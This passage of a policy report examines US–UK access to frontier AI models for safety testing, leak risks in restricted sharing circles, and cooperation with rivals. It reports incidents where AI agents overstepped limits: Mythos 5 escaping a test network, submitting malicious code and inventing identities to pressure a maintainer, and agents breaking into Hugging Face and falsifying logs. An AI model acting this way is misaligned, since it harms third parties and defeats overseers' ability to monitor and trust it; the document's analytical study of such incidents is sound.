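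Lutnick used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that his letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

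The department had to interpret both powers very broadly. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The department had also never used a rule about hostile intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, according to Mayer Brown.

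Public accounts of the letter mention no exemption for allied institutes, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counts them among the bodies whose access Washington restricted. After weeks of negotiation, the European Union had won an offer of access to Mythos in early June, but lost it within days. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but all of them were American.

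According to Digital Policy Alert, the department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In July, UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in a cyber evaluation, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. UK AISI did not get it. The Financial Times reported that comparable American bodies did, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro reported that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The EU's cyber security agency did not have 5.1 either, but began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after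 long talks.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. Mint quotes him as writing that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. With this careful wording, he no longer claimed that the institute tests every model. Legislators also seem to have had trouble questioning the institute at all. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had not been confirmed until that week.

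On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office led by Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior US official, according to CNA. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

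The White House request is even less clearly connected with particular models. Anthropic gave no explanation beyond stating that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and press accounts don't date the request, so it may have come before or after the company's decision. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed the link.

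### The American and British cases

The unnamed US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. The official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

That claim has some basis. The executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to give the US government access before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. British testers could still test a model before its public release if the Americans finished in time, which may be how UK AISI came to test GPT-6 Astra. But Bloomberg described the September request as a change of policy, and British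 ministers would have had little reason to lobby against a practice that had never caused them problems.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can tackle them alone. It avoided criticising Washington, and officials played down the effect on the institute.

Both positions have some merit. If American agencies use a new model to find a flaw in widely used software, and the maker patches it, British hospitals are safer too. That favours letting the Americans go first. But such patches don't protect systems that only the British government uses. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to help find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

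American officials could also have cited an accident during UK AISI's July evaluation in London, when Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and submitted malicious code to a real software project. Kumari reports that the model invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic said the attack failed. American developers have had similar accidents, so the incident is a better argument for securing every test environment than for keeping models away from foreigners.

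### The reversal and what followed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times, reported that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Narayan confirmed the outcome on the record the next day, saying Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" and implying that the institute had never lost it.

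The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles that had brought together ministers and technology executives. Besides his warning about relying on someone else's technology, he told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test "the latest generation of models", according to NDTV Profit, but he made no such prediction about later generations.

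OpenAI's next release supports him. On 1 December UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The test environment, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network in which the designers planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had expected the environment to remain useful for months. OpenAI said the testers had used a pre-release version of the model, so at least one American developer had resumed early access in practice.

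Anthropic and UK AISI were also still cooperating in October, when both published investigations of the July accident. But the investigations concerned Mythos 5, so outsiders cannot learn anything from them about access to Anthropic's newer models.

### Did the allies go on sharing?

Between the two restrictions, the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But the White House saw an advantage in having American models first, and British access to them depended on what it decided that month.

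Washington relented quickly both times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the autumn interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. UK AISI's difficulties lasted 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Either way, the premise that members keep sharing when their interests diverge holds only weakly. The two governments repaired the arrangement, but nothing obliged Washington to do so, and both interruptions involved the new and powerful models that most needed a second opinion.

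Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW suggested waiting to see whether UK AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release, which would make Mythos 5.1 look like an exception. According to Kelly, Anthropic also declined to submit Claude Opus 5.5, which it released three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The company did not confirm that it had declined.

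### Whether a short delay harms safety

A few weeks make little difference to a government's view of the general trend. In an open letter to business leaders in April, the UK government cited UK AISI's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. At that rate, capabilities grow by about 10 per cent in 17 days and 25 per cent in 40, which is smaller than the margin of error in scores based on ten attempts at a test.

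Delay matters more for fixing flaws, because the time left depends on the release date. Suppose a developer plans to release a finished model in 40 days. If the American review takes 30 days, British testers have ten left, and the developer has even less time to fix what they find. If the developer instead releases the model after 30 days, the British have no time to test it before release.

UK AISI can start testing a publicly available model on launch day, but without the developer's help it can test only the version with the safeguards on. The launch of Mythos 5.1 did not give it this access, because Anthropic released the model only to approved organisations.

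A late start also delays warnings. Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that UK AISI published its test results within six days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, and that the government wrote to business leaders two days later. A 17-day wait would have pushed the letter into May. Companies could probably have coped with the delay, since the letter's advice was mostly about basic security, but they would have had less time to prepare for the next model.

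Forty-two security specialists and executives made a stronger complaint about the June ban in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. They argued that the ban took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could use other models, including Chinese ones only months behind. This is a good argument against switching a model off for everyone, but a much weaker one against asking one institute to wait.

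### What Britain could offer in return

Britain's strongest offer is its testers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than the US centre. UK AISI can pay technical experts double a regular civil servant's salary, according to Farrell, and its work helps American companies understand their own products. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July accident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

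Britain has already given away much of what it could trade for better access. UK AISI's testing software is free, and evaluators in the United States use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The institute could refuse to share its private test environments with the US centre until access improved, but it would then lose American results to compare with its own.

Staff would be easier to trade. The US centre is short of people, and British specialists on loan there could join the first review instead of waiting for it to end. The two governments have been discussing staff exchanges since their 2024 memorandum. But the loaned staff would be foreign nationals, so another order like the one in June would send them home unless Washington exempted them.

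Some Americans would want other concessions in return for access. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. Ministers could hardly give up a domestic law each time a new model came out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute depended less on early access, by putting more effort into subjects such as tracing AI agents' actions and verifying what developers do.

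### Whether a law or treaty would help

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, said that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could require developers to submit a model to UK AISI before they sell it in Britain. A company that received an informal request from the White House could then reply that British law required it to submit the model.

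Such a law would have done nothing about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. In June, the company could not have complied with it without breaking American law. A developer could also respond by launching later in Britain, or not at all.

The European Union already has legal powers of this kind. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. OpenAI has shared prototypes with UK AISI and met with it weekly, probably partly because the institute can't punish anyone. If Parliament gave the institute such powers, developers might hand over what the law required and stop volunteering the rest.

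A policy paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access from one another rather than rely on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would at least bind the US government, which caused the trouble in June. But Congress could override them, as it overrode a wartime promise with the McMahon Act, and American negotiators would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason Lutnick gave for his order.

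A narrower promise might be worth more because Washington would have less reason to break it. The Commerce Department could exempt allied institutes from any future ban, as it exempted American companies on 26 June. The White House could keep its head start but limit it. British testers would receive each model when the American review ended or after 30 days, whichever came first, and developers would not release the model before then.

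## Leaks and independent discovery: how long a restricted result stays restricted

British testers who get an American model before its release will learn things about it that would help an attacker. Sharing such results within a restricted group is worthwhile only if the members can keep them secret and outsiders would need a useful length of time to get them another way.

A restricted result can get out if someone leaks or steals it, a member deliberately passes it on, or an outsider discovers it independently. Background checks and access controls help against leaks and theft. To stop members from deliberately passing results on, governments mostly rely on the third-party rule and on choosing partners who will respect it. They cannot prevent independent discovery, since a student who has never heard of UK AISI may find the same jailbreak its staff found.

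### How the risk grows with membership

Suppose each of n members has the same probability q of leaking a result in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that none of them leaks it that year is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

The table uses an invented q of 3 per cent for circles the size of the US–UK partnership, the Five Eyes and the international network. The last two columns give the average time until the result leaks or outsiders discover it independently, whichever comes first, assuming that outsiders would discover it after exactly six months or exactly five years.

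| Members | Chance of a leak within a year | Time until a leak is as likely as not | Average secrecy if outsiders need six months | Average secrecy if outsiders need five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 11.4 years | 5.9 months | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 14% | 4.6 years | 5.8 months | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 26% | 2.3 years | 5.6 months | 2.6 years |

Expanding the group from two members to ten shortens the period of secrecy by about ten days if outsiders would find the result in six months anyway, and by about 21 months if they would need five years. Governments can therefore share short-lived secrets fairly widely, but should be much more careful with secrets that could last.

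In practice, some members are more likely to leak than others. If nine members each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year and a tenth has a 15 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22 per cent. Without the tenth member, it would be 9 per cent.

The formula also treats each member institute as a single leaker, but the risk depends on how many people can read the result. If 100 people at an institute can read it, and each has a 0.03 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the institute's risk is about 3 per cent. Ten institutes that each let ten people read it would together have the same risk.

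Leaks may also be correlated, for instance because the members keep their results on a shared computer system. In the extreme case, where either all ten members' results leak or none do, the circle's risk is 3 per cent rather than 26. But a shared system is a more attractive target, so q would probably be higher.

A member institute is more likely to leak something than to leak a particular jailbreak, because a thief who copies some of its files may not copy the one that describes that jailbreak.

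### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has given security companies early details of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, so that they can protect their customers before attackers learn of the flaws. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement. By 2025 the program had about 100 members, and most got 24 hours' notice, though a smaller group could get two weeks, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

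In March 2012 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later it learned that someone had published code that used the flaw to crash computers. Writing for Microsoft in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match information the company had shared with members of its Active Protections Program.

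Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw, had good evidence of a leak. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the code contained a packet (a small unit of network data) that he had written himself and sent in with his report. Someone who had found the flaw independently would have written a different packet. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* the removal of the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech for breaking its agreement. The damage was limited because the fix was already available, though many customers had probably not installed it yet.

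The suspected leak of 2025 involved a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which a Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated at a hacking competition in Berlin that May. Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attacks began on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its fix, and the attackers soon found a way round the fix. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

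*After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro as saying, "A leak happened here somewhere." Microsoft would say only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (Claims Journal, 2025). The case for a leak rests largely on timing, which is weaker evidence than Auriemma's packet. Hackers had also known since the competition that SharePoint had a flaw worth looking for.

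Microsoft suspected two other members in 2021, after a global attack on its email servers. Three of the programme's first 17 years therefore had a known or suspected leak. If the programme had 100 members throughout and each had a 3 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, almost every year should have had a leak. The record fits a q of about 0.2 per cent, which would give a circle of ten a risk of 2 per cent a year. The true rate is probably higher, since Microsoft can't have caught every leak. The programme's members also need to keep each secret for two weeks at most, whereas an institute might want to protect a set of test questions for years.

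Some members may have passed information on because their government wanted it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The Wire China found that 12 of the programme's 19 Chinese members also supported a database of flaws run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of those 12 had a status that requires them to submit at least 20 flaws a year. Tighter security would not stop a member from passing information on if its managers thought they were obeying the law.

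Microsoft now gives companies that are legally required to report flaws to third parties only general information, six hours before it releases a fix, and never sends them sample attack code. Longer-standing members of its sharing program without such duties can get five days' notice. Microsoft also makes applicants declare any such obligation. AI institutes could ask prospective partners to do the same, and the answer would matter for a regulator such as the European Commission's AI Office.

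### Snowden and Teixeira

The Five Eyes have stricter rules than Microsoft but far more people to watch. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents. About 1.4 million people held American top secret clearances at the time. Most could not have opened the files he copied, but the Guardian reported that 850,000 American employees and contractors had access to GCHQ databases.

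The US House intelligence committee later said Edward Snowden took 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputed. A British official told a court that files seized from a journalist's partner included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents. Britain had lost control of its secrets through an ally's contractor. The documents also showed that Australia had tried to monitor the Indonesian president's phone, and Indonesia suspended military and intelligence cooperation with Australia.

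The NSA then began requiring two people for some tasks that system administrators had done alone. In 2015 Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, one of the programmes Snowden had exposed.

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified material to an online chat group. He had posted hundreds of pages, including material on shortages in Ukraine's air defences and American spying on allies, and had been posting for months before officials noticed. He held a top secret clearance, as did more than a million other Americans. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

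The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he had no need to see, and that some of his superiors failed to report it. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon ordered units to keep better track of top secret documents and of who needed access to them.

Both men worked with computer systems, which gave them access to much more than they needed to read. UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so it should find it easier to track who has opened a file, as long as it also tracks the people who run its servers. Both leaks became public, so they are not typical of theft. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold allied secrets to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. An institute could have a jailbreak stolen in the same way and still believe it was secret.

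### What the lag of open-weight models measures

Even a circle that never leaked could not stop outsiders from catching up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months. The institute matched each open-weight model to a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the institute's simulated networks, it was nearly seven months behind, though the institute was less confident in this comparison because it had only a few networks.

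Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models across capabilities in general in early 2026. In *Open-weight models*, it estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking alone in October, when GLM-5.3 was the strongest model with published weights.

The lag depends heavily on the test. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). On that score alone, there would appear to be no lag. But *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

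Models with similar average scores can differ widely on the hardest tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to build attacks on the Chrome browser's software, it didn't gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in an average of 20 of them.

All these figures measure how soon outsiders get a model of similar ability, not how soon they rediscover a safety result. An attacker looking for a jailbreak in a closed model needs patience and access to that model, but doesn't need a model of equal strength. One attacker might find the jailbreak in an afternoon, while another might never find it. Outsiders may never rediscover a remedy if few people are working on the problem, and they are very unlikely to write the same test questions that an institute has kept private.

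Some of the catching up may not be independent either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so keeping institutes' test results secret would not hinder it.

The lag between closed and downloadable models still limits how long some results can stay secret. If UK AISI discovers that a closed model can take over a company's network, outsiders will probably be able to download a similar model within a year and test it themselves. They can also use it to look for other secrets. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

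Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long delayed publishing the details of security flaws. It normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after it releases a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The delay protected them better when few people had the skill to work out a flaw from its fix. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned eight of them into working attacks without human help. It also produced eight working attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code.

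Secrecy about AI safeguards may last longer. When a company changes the safeguards on its own servers, attackers can only send requests and see which ones now fail, because they have no copy of the change to study.

### Which results are worth restricting

A restricted result stays secret until someone leaks it or discovers it independently. UK AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Secrecy in general also gives defenders time to prepare, but it does little good if nobody uses that time to fix something.

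Of the six kinds of safety result, test methods and remedies are usually the least worth restricting. Attackers gain little from most of them, and every developer that doesn't hear of a remedy leaves its customers less safe. The exception is a remedy that reveals the weakness it fixes. The developer should then try to get it to users before attackers can study it, as with Firefox.

Institutes also have little reason to restrict a released model's capability scores, since other people can test the model. Transcripts of successful attacks are more useful to an attacker, so a circle of institutes could reasonably keep them secret until models with published weights can do the same things and attackers can make their own transcripts. UK AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks at about $46 for GLM-5.2, and an attacker could build a similar network to practise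 on.

An incident report makes it urgent to find out who else has the same gap in their defences. If an institute warns the people who run similar systems, it can keep the technical details within the circle while they close the gap. If it can't reach them all privately, publishing is probably safer, because attackers already know about a method that one of them has used.

There is a strong case for keeping a weakness in a closed model's safeguards secret, because it has to stay secret only until the developer fixes it. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent. Even if q, each member's chance of leaking in a year, were 3 per cent, a group of ten would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of leaking a jailbreak in a week. But most of the ten could not help with the fix, so there is little reason to tell them before it is ready.

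Nobody can fix a jailbreak in a model that people have already downloaded, so the institutes sharing it would have to keep it secret for as long as people used the model. Meanwhile, anyone with a copy could search for the same weakness without limit. Attackers can also remove the safeguards altogether, so they may not need the jailbreak, and secrecy would achieve very little.

Private test questions and environments benefit most from being shared with only a few institutes. Outsiders are unlikely to recreate them exactly, so keeping them secret depends almost entirely on preventing leaks. If q is 3 per cent, two institutes could share a set of questions for 11 years before the chance of a leak reached 50 per cent, but ten could share it for just over two years. Models may improve enough to make the questions too easy well before then, as UK AISI found with its Zero Energy network.

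## People outside the circle: developers, other governments and China

When two institutes keep a set of test questions to themselves for years, they withhold it from outsiders who might have used it well, but this does little harm because few people outside an institute need test questions. Secrecy does more harm when it covers a flaw in a model, which usually only the developer can fix, or an accident, which any government whose hospitals use the model would want to know about.

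### Developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described flaws that the British and American institutes reported to them, and staff from OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week while working on safeguards together. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given UK AISI early access. A company that gives an institute access to a model can expect to hear what the institute finds, so these developers lose little when the institutes keep results from the public.

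An institute does not have to ask the developer before testing a model that anyone can use or download, but it then has no regular meeting at which to report a flaw. Britain and the United States published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. To improve the model's safeguards in response, Moonshot's engineers would have needed transcripts showing which requests the model should have refused, and probably more time.

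Once a model's weights are public, the developer can fix a flaw only in the next version. Companies that run the model for customers can add their own filters, and anyone with a copy can train it further. An institute that wants a flaw fixed everywhere would have to reach everyone with a copy, and it doesn't know who most of them are.

Whether the developer of an open-weight model needs a private warning about a flaw depends on who the flaw would harm. A warning about a jailbreak achieves little, since attackers can remove the model's safeguards anyway. But if a stranger can take over an agent by hiding instructions in an email, the victim is whoever runs the agent, which might be a hospital in Manchester using a Chinese model because it is cheap. British testers would then have good reason to warn the Chinese developer.

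The institutes would also have a reason to hesitate before warning Moonshot about an attack that works on its model. If China applied its 48-hour reporting rule for software flaws to AI models, the warning would soon reach the Chinese government. If the same attack worked on American agents, Chinese intelligence could use it against them until their developers had fixed the flaw.

### Three groups of governments

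Only the United States, Britain and Australia belong to both the Five Eyes and the network and also signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026.

| Members | Five Eyes | Network | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | No |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
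| European Commission, France, Kenya | No | Yes | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes |

The list of signatories may have grown since. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The Five Eyes grew out of wartime code-breaking, and the network brings together governments that have a body to test AI or want one. The declaration comes from Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure what the AI industry needs, from minerals and chips to electricity. The State Department described the first partners as home to the most important companies and investors in the AI supply chain, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. That explains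 why the Gulf states are included. The United Arab Emirates is to host a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which The National lists among the results of President Trump's 2025 visit.

Pax Silica is larger than the group that signed in November. In June, its members included Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, and 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

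The San Francisco signatories agreed to protect two categories, defined in the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, energy, communications and data systems. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five subjects for them, including supply chain cooperation and "SI security and resilience". The signatories could not agree on a name for the technology, so a footnote explains that some of them use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

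The text doesn't require signatories to test models or share safety results. Because the definition includes knowledge, a cautious official could even cite it as a reason to withhold a test method from a country that hadn't signed. The security working group might one day exchange findings, but the signatories would first need rules for protecting them. For example, Israel's large cyber security industry could help check a finding about hacking, but Israel's intelligence services could also use that finding.

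Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia belong to none of the three groups, although their hospitals, banks and ministries can buy the same models as those in member countries. These countries need to know if a model invents drug doses in Portuguese or an agent has got into a government computer, but they rarely need a working jailbreak or a transcript of an attack. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australian officials can raise such a case with partners in all three groups, while Brazilian officials would depend on OpenAI or ordinary diplomacy.

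Excluded governments can read what UK AISI and the network publish, which covers much of what they need. They lost a source when the US centre stopped publishing its assessments, which most hurts governments that can't run their own tests.

### The case for helping a rival

In the early 1960s, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. A missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one fired on orders. An accident with a Chinese AI system could similarly harm other countries, since an agent that escapes from a test can reach computers anywhere. In an American case reported by Reuters and cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

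*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when such help succeeds. It compares four cases in which the United States considered sharing nuclear safety and security technology: with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, with China in the 1990s, with Pakistan around the time of the September 11 attacks, and with Russia from 1994 to 2007. The United States had strong reasons to want all four countries' weapons to be safer, but it shared much more with some than with others.

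Ding argues that the technology matters as well as the politics. The Americans could describe the basic design of an early link to the Soviets without revealing how their weapons worked. By the 1990s the links were far more complex and closely tied to the design of the weapon. A general description would no longer have helped the Chinese much, and a useful one would have given away secrets, so the Americans refused. They helped Pakistan guard its weapons but did not share their advanced links.

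Complex techniques also depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside an expert and can't fully write down. Specialists have to spend time together to pass it on, and each conversation risks revealing too much. American and Russian weapons scientists were able to share such knowledge after the Cold War because they had built trust through years of joint work. American and Chinese scientists had begun to meet too, but accusations of Chinese spying at American laboratories ended most of those contacts in the late 1990s.

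Some AI precautions, like the early links, can be shared without giving anything away. For example, an American tester could explain to a Chinese laboratory, on one page, why agents under evaluation should have no route to the internet. The classifiers Anthropic uses to screen conversations are more like the later links. To teach another company to build them well, Anthropic would have to show how they score real attacks and which questions about weapons they look for. Even OpenAI and UK AISI, which trust each other, needed months of meetings to improve similar safeguards.

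There are only four cases, and they differ in more than the technology. The Soviet Union was a rival in an arms race, and Russia in the 1990s was poor and willing to accept American money. It is also easier to see what a lock on a weapon does than what makes a language model safe.

### Which AI safety work carries the least risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, described the risks a government takes when it works with a rival on AI safety. The joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that testers want to protect. The rival might also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

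Bucknall and colleagues considered four areas of work and judged two of them easier to cooperate on. One is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Governments can agree in advance on what a check may reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty did this when they let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in an AI data centre might still notice how its owners protect it, and a partner helping to develop verification tools could hide a way to fake compliance in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws.

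The other easier area is protocols, meaning written rules and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These mostly set down what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves.

Infrastructure is harder to share safely because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous systems, although sharing general testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect reveals little. Evaluation work is also harder to share, which is awkward because AI institutes mostly test models. Good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use that skill too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers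 later built this into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased content and research into why test scores are unreliable carry much less risk.

Bucknall and colleagues looked only at risks and left the benefits to later work, so the areas they found safest may not be the most useful ones. For example, rivals could safely share what they know about proving that a language model meets a specification, because methods for doing so barely exist.

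Much safety research reaches China without any agreement. Since 2017, when China overtook Britain, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with Chinese co-authors than with those from any other country, though they write most without foreign co-authors.

### When knowing about a rival adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) uses a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Its results suggest that rivals may be safer if they know less about each other.

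Each team has skill c and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

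Suppose two teams each have a skill level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and e is 1. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

Suppose each team knows both teams' skill levels, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It gains by doing so if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), the payoff from letting the leader win. The leader is secure only if it keeps s at or below d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. The average risk over all possible leads is 67 per cent.

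Knowledge of each other makes this race safer when the lead is more than 0.5, because the leader then has room to be careful, but the lead is that large only a quarter of the time. If e, the level of hostility, falls to 0.5, the average risk with full knowledge drops to 42 per cent. Talks that made the two sides less hostile could therefore outweigh the harm from what they learned about each other. In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also rises with the number of teams, and it is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill.

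The result depends on strong assumptions. The first AI must be so powerful that finishing second counts for little, every precaution must slow a team down, and the teams must be unable to make and enforce a deal. The only knowledge that spreads in the model is about skill. The model leaves out the possibility that one team could give the other a remedy that makes precautions slow development less, so that both could take more care at the same speed.

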